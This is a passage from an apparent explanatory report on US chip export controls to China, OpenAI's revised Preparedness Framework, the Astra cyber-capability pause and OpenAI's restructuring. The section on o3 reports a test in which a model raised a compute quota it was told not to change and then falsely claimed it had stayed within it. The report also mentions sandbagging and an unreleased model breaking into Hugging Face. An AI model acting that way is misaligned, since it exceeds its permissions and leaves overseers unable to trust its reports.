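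On 31 July the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. The US government's 15% share of those sales would be $7.5 million.

Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200. This chip has the same computing speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than the H20. The formal change took effect on 15 January 2026, nine months after the government restricted the H20. BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began to review applications case by case, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The limits for this review are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory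 bandwidth of 6.5 TB per second. Exporters must have a third party test the chips in the United States, check who will use them, including remotely, and certify that US customers have enough supply.

The government also found a new way to take its share, a 25% tariff it collects when chips bound for China enter the United States on their way there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A tariff on imports is easier to defend under the Constitution than a charge on exports.

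Beijing again held back the sales. By early March it had restricted purchases and Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the chips, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Huang said that orders had arrived and production was restarting. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. In August, China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

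Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, and then stopped. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecast included no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). US policy still allows H200 licences case by case.

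### Was the requirement a good idea?

Supporters of the April requirement argued that the H20 filled a gap in China. Running models was taking a growing share of AI computing, partly because newer models reason at length before they answer. Training was also changing, with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Fast memory therefore helps with this kind of training as well as with running models.

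Figures on Chinese supply give this argument some support. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 each, Nvidia's $4.6 billion in sales represents at least 300,000 H20s in a single quarter. Huawei's Ascend 910C computes about five times as fast as an H20 but has less memory bandwidth, at 3.2 TB per second. By Kessler's figure, those H20s had nearly twice the combined memory bandwidth of Huawei's output for the whole year, but just over a quarter of its computing speed. Some outside estimates of Huawei's production were several times higher, which would make the H20 less important.

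Huang argued that the controls hurt the United States more than China, because Nvidia lost a market he valued at about $50 billion a year and Chinese rivals gained customers and a reason to improve. By October 2025 he was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). In May 2026 he said that Nvidia had largely ceded the market and that Huawei was doing well (Zafar, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*).

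Nvidia did lose the Chinese market, but from July 2025 Beijing was at least as responsible for this as Washington. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The April notice probably strengthened Beijing's resolve by showing Chinese buyers how suddenly their supply could end, but the policy of self-sufficiency was much older. The damage to Nvidia was smaller than Huang's warnings implied, since its quarterly revenue rose from $44.1 billion in early 2025 to $115.8 billion in late 2026.

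His claim that Chinese chips would take over has held up better for sales than for quality. In March 2026 the H200, by then a generation old, was still more powerful than any chip Chinese companies offered, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model also shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, a newer Nvidia system that the US does not allow into China. Chinese laboratories evidently still preferred Nvidia's hardware for their most demanding work, and the controls had not stopped them from using it. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggested that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

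### Renting chips abroad, and the bills in Congress

A Chinese company already needed a US licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance dated 31 May. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this arrangement. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

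Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Sites that run as one system count together towards the limit, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips.

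Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the changes could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, far more than it ever earned from the H20 in China. Kress expected demand from other customers to make up for any loss. The interim rule is open for comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested.

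Congress may soon go further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would let BIS regulate the rental of computing power directly, whereas the November rule works through exports and transfers of the chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

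*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package, and Trump would still have to sign it. If the package becomes law, the administration could not reopen Blackwell sales during the ban simply by granting licences, which is how it reopened H20 sales after three months.

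## OpenAI's revised safety framework and the letter against its restructuring

In April 2025, no binding US rule determined which AI models OpenAI could build. The company's safety framework set out when it would hold back a dangerous model, and its founding documents put the benefit of humanity ahead of investors' profits. It was unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI could hold it to either promise. OpenAI rewrote the framework on 15 April. In a letter dated 17 April, 37 signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that would have freed the company from much of its duty to humanity.

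### What the framework covers

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
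- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could plausibly reach the scale given above.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy would exist.

OpenAI calls the three areas that meet all five criteria "Tracked Categories." Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a Critical capability opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

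| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
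| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The second Critical test for self-improvement is close to the overall pace that *AI 2027* gives its fictional company in June 2027. Outsiders can't easily check the High test, because only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were in 2024.

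If a model reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must keep it under strong security during development and add safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI must provide only the security. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

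### Who decides

Before a major release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also report how it could cause harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. SAG then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

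The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and may decide without consulting it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Everyone with a formal say therefore works for OpenAI or sits on its board. OpenAI promises independent testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

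### What changed from version 1

Version 1 had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI said it dropped the lower two because they had played no practical part in its preparedness work. But they had given the public some early warning, as when OpenAI rated GPT-4o, then its main model, Medium for persuasion in 2024.

Version 2 no longer tracks persuasion. In version 1, a model reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed a response from society. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but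 thought OpenAI still had to do its part. He also reported an evaluation by OpenAI's model o3 that recommended restoring persuasion at least as a "Research Category". Version 2 uses this label for five areas that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, including nuclear weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on tests.

The most contentious addition allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, limiting how much its own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

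These conditions are weakest in the case that matters most, where a rival has published the weights of a model with High biological capability and no safeguards. Almost any safeguard OpenAI kept would be more protective than the rival's, and OpenAI could argue that weakening its own adds little risk because terrorists can already use the other model. OpenAI would still have to announce the change, which would expose it to criticism, but it decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions.

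Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that version 2 explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. He also welcomed its attention to models that might act against their developer during internal use. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards do not specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

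### From o3 to Astra

OpenAI first applied version 2 of its Preparedness Framework to o3 and o4-mini, which it released on 16 April 2025. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the models, its Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached the High threshold in any category. The security firm Pattern Labs found that o3 could solve 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

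In another test described in the card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave one of the models 100 credits of computing power and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and later reported that it had stayed within the limit. Version 2 places this behaviour in a Research Category, "undermining safeguards", and requires a response only if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, so it required none here.

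In June 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were approaching High capability in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product met the threshold.

The first Critical case began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Another unreleased OpenAI model had separately broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused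 AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in AI development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It released GPT-6 Astra the same month, and the model's system card (2026) calls it the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

The framework clearly influenced OpenAI's decisions, but whether the company complied with it is less clear. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under new controls, including stronger isolation from the internet and constant monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If these controls amount to a Critical standard, OpenAI was free to continue once it had specified them. But version 2 contains no such standard, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model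 reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Version 2 appears to still be in force in December 2026, since OpenAI judged Astra against its thresholds in September and does not seem to have published a newer version. There is some dispute about who carries it out. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

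Outside rules now partly overlap with the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under a California law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It covers "harmful manipulation", so regulation has brought a risk close to persuasion back into OpenAI's frameworks. OpenAI describes some practices in the Preparedness Framework as going beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's history as a charity provides the most promising outside check on those practices.

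### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million in donations. It needed far more to pay for computing power, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept full control of the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors could earn returns only up to a cap, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it.

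In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the restructuring and transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. Two days later, former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing the company. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), addressed to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, was dated 17 April and became public the following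 week.

Thirty-five people and two organisations signed it. Ten of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Others were the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law. Their argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity rather than "the private gain of any person". Building AGI is only a means to that purpose.
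2. Under Delaware law, directors of a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance it. They have no authority to approve a deal that clearly threatens it.
3. Nonprofit control protects the purpose, as Altman told Congress in 2023. Giving it up would end or endanger six safeguards: the priority of the mission over profit, the directors' enforceable duty to the public, the profit cap, a mostly independent board, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI, and a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead.
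4. No price could compensate for losing control, because the nonprofit could not buy similar influence over AGI elsewhere. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.
5. The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties. After the restructuring, only shareholders could sue over how the company balanced profit and purpose, so the attorneys general had to act first.

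The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, since control of a company that is falling behind may do little for humanity. The signatories replied that falling behind matters only if the world is better off with OpenAI leading, and that nonprofit control was the main difference between OpenAI and its rivals. They also accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests and breaking a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety.

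### OpenAI's case

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, although the company would still remove its profit caps. OpenAI said it had consulted civic leaders and both attorneys general, so it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced the decision.

Ten days later the company's lawyers defended the new plan in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answers the petition of 9 April. They argued mainly that donations could not pay for the growing amount of computing power its models needed. GPT-3 had needed over 17,000 times as much as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Many investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made a new structure a condition. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if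 OpenAI could not compete, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

They also denied that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets. When the nonprofit transferred assets to its subsidiary in 2019, it received a stake that an independent valuation had found to be fair. It is not unusual for a charity to control a business. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. The lawyers even quoted the former employees' brief, which called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard" of the mission.

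The need for capital is a good reason to offer ordinary shares, but it does not explain why the nonprofit should lose control. By May OpenAI was no longer asking for the nonprofit to give up control, and the dispute moved to what "control" meant. In a second letter that month, Not for Private Gain (2025) pointed out that even a controlling shareholder can do little more than elect and remove directors. Directors chosen by the nonprofit would still have to weigh profit against the mission, and if it fired them, their replacements would have the same duties. No reported case in more than a decade showed a shareholder enforcing a Delaware public benefit corporation's public purpose.

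### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bonta and Jennings obtained 20 concessions, set out in memoranda with the company, before agreeing not to object. The table is based on Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
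| Nonprofit's control | Full management | None | Appoints directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mostly independent board | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19%, from press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

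The letter's organisers judged the result "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the original plan. They most regretted the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. They also worried that the nonprofit's right to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years could give it a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution.

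Musk's lawsuit was still pending when OpenAI completed the restructuring. One question in the case was whether his early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust. In April 2025, Bonta's office had refused Musk's request to sue on California's behalf.

The safety concessions give the Preparedness Framework an outside check that it lacked in April. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee is now part of the nonprofit's board, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so Altman's approval under the framework is no longer enough if the committee objects. If its members let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general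 can in principle intervene. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's offices at least every quarter.

The value of this check depends on the people who apply it. In October 2025 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and the attorneys general required only one more director from outside that board within a year. The committee's exact powers depend partly on an unpublished document from September 2024. The organisers doubted that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

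The wording also applies more naturally to a release than to an accident during development. The committee oversees development too, but its strongest power in the memoranda is to halt a release, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. OpenAI did not mention the committee in either of its August 2026 posts about Astra and the pause.
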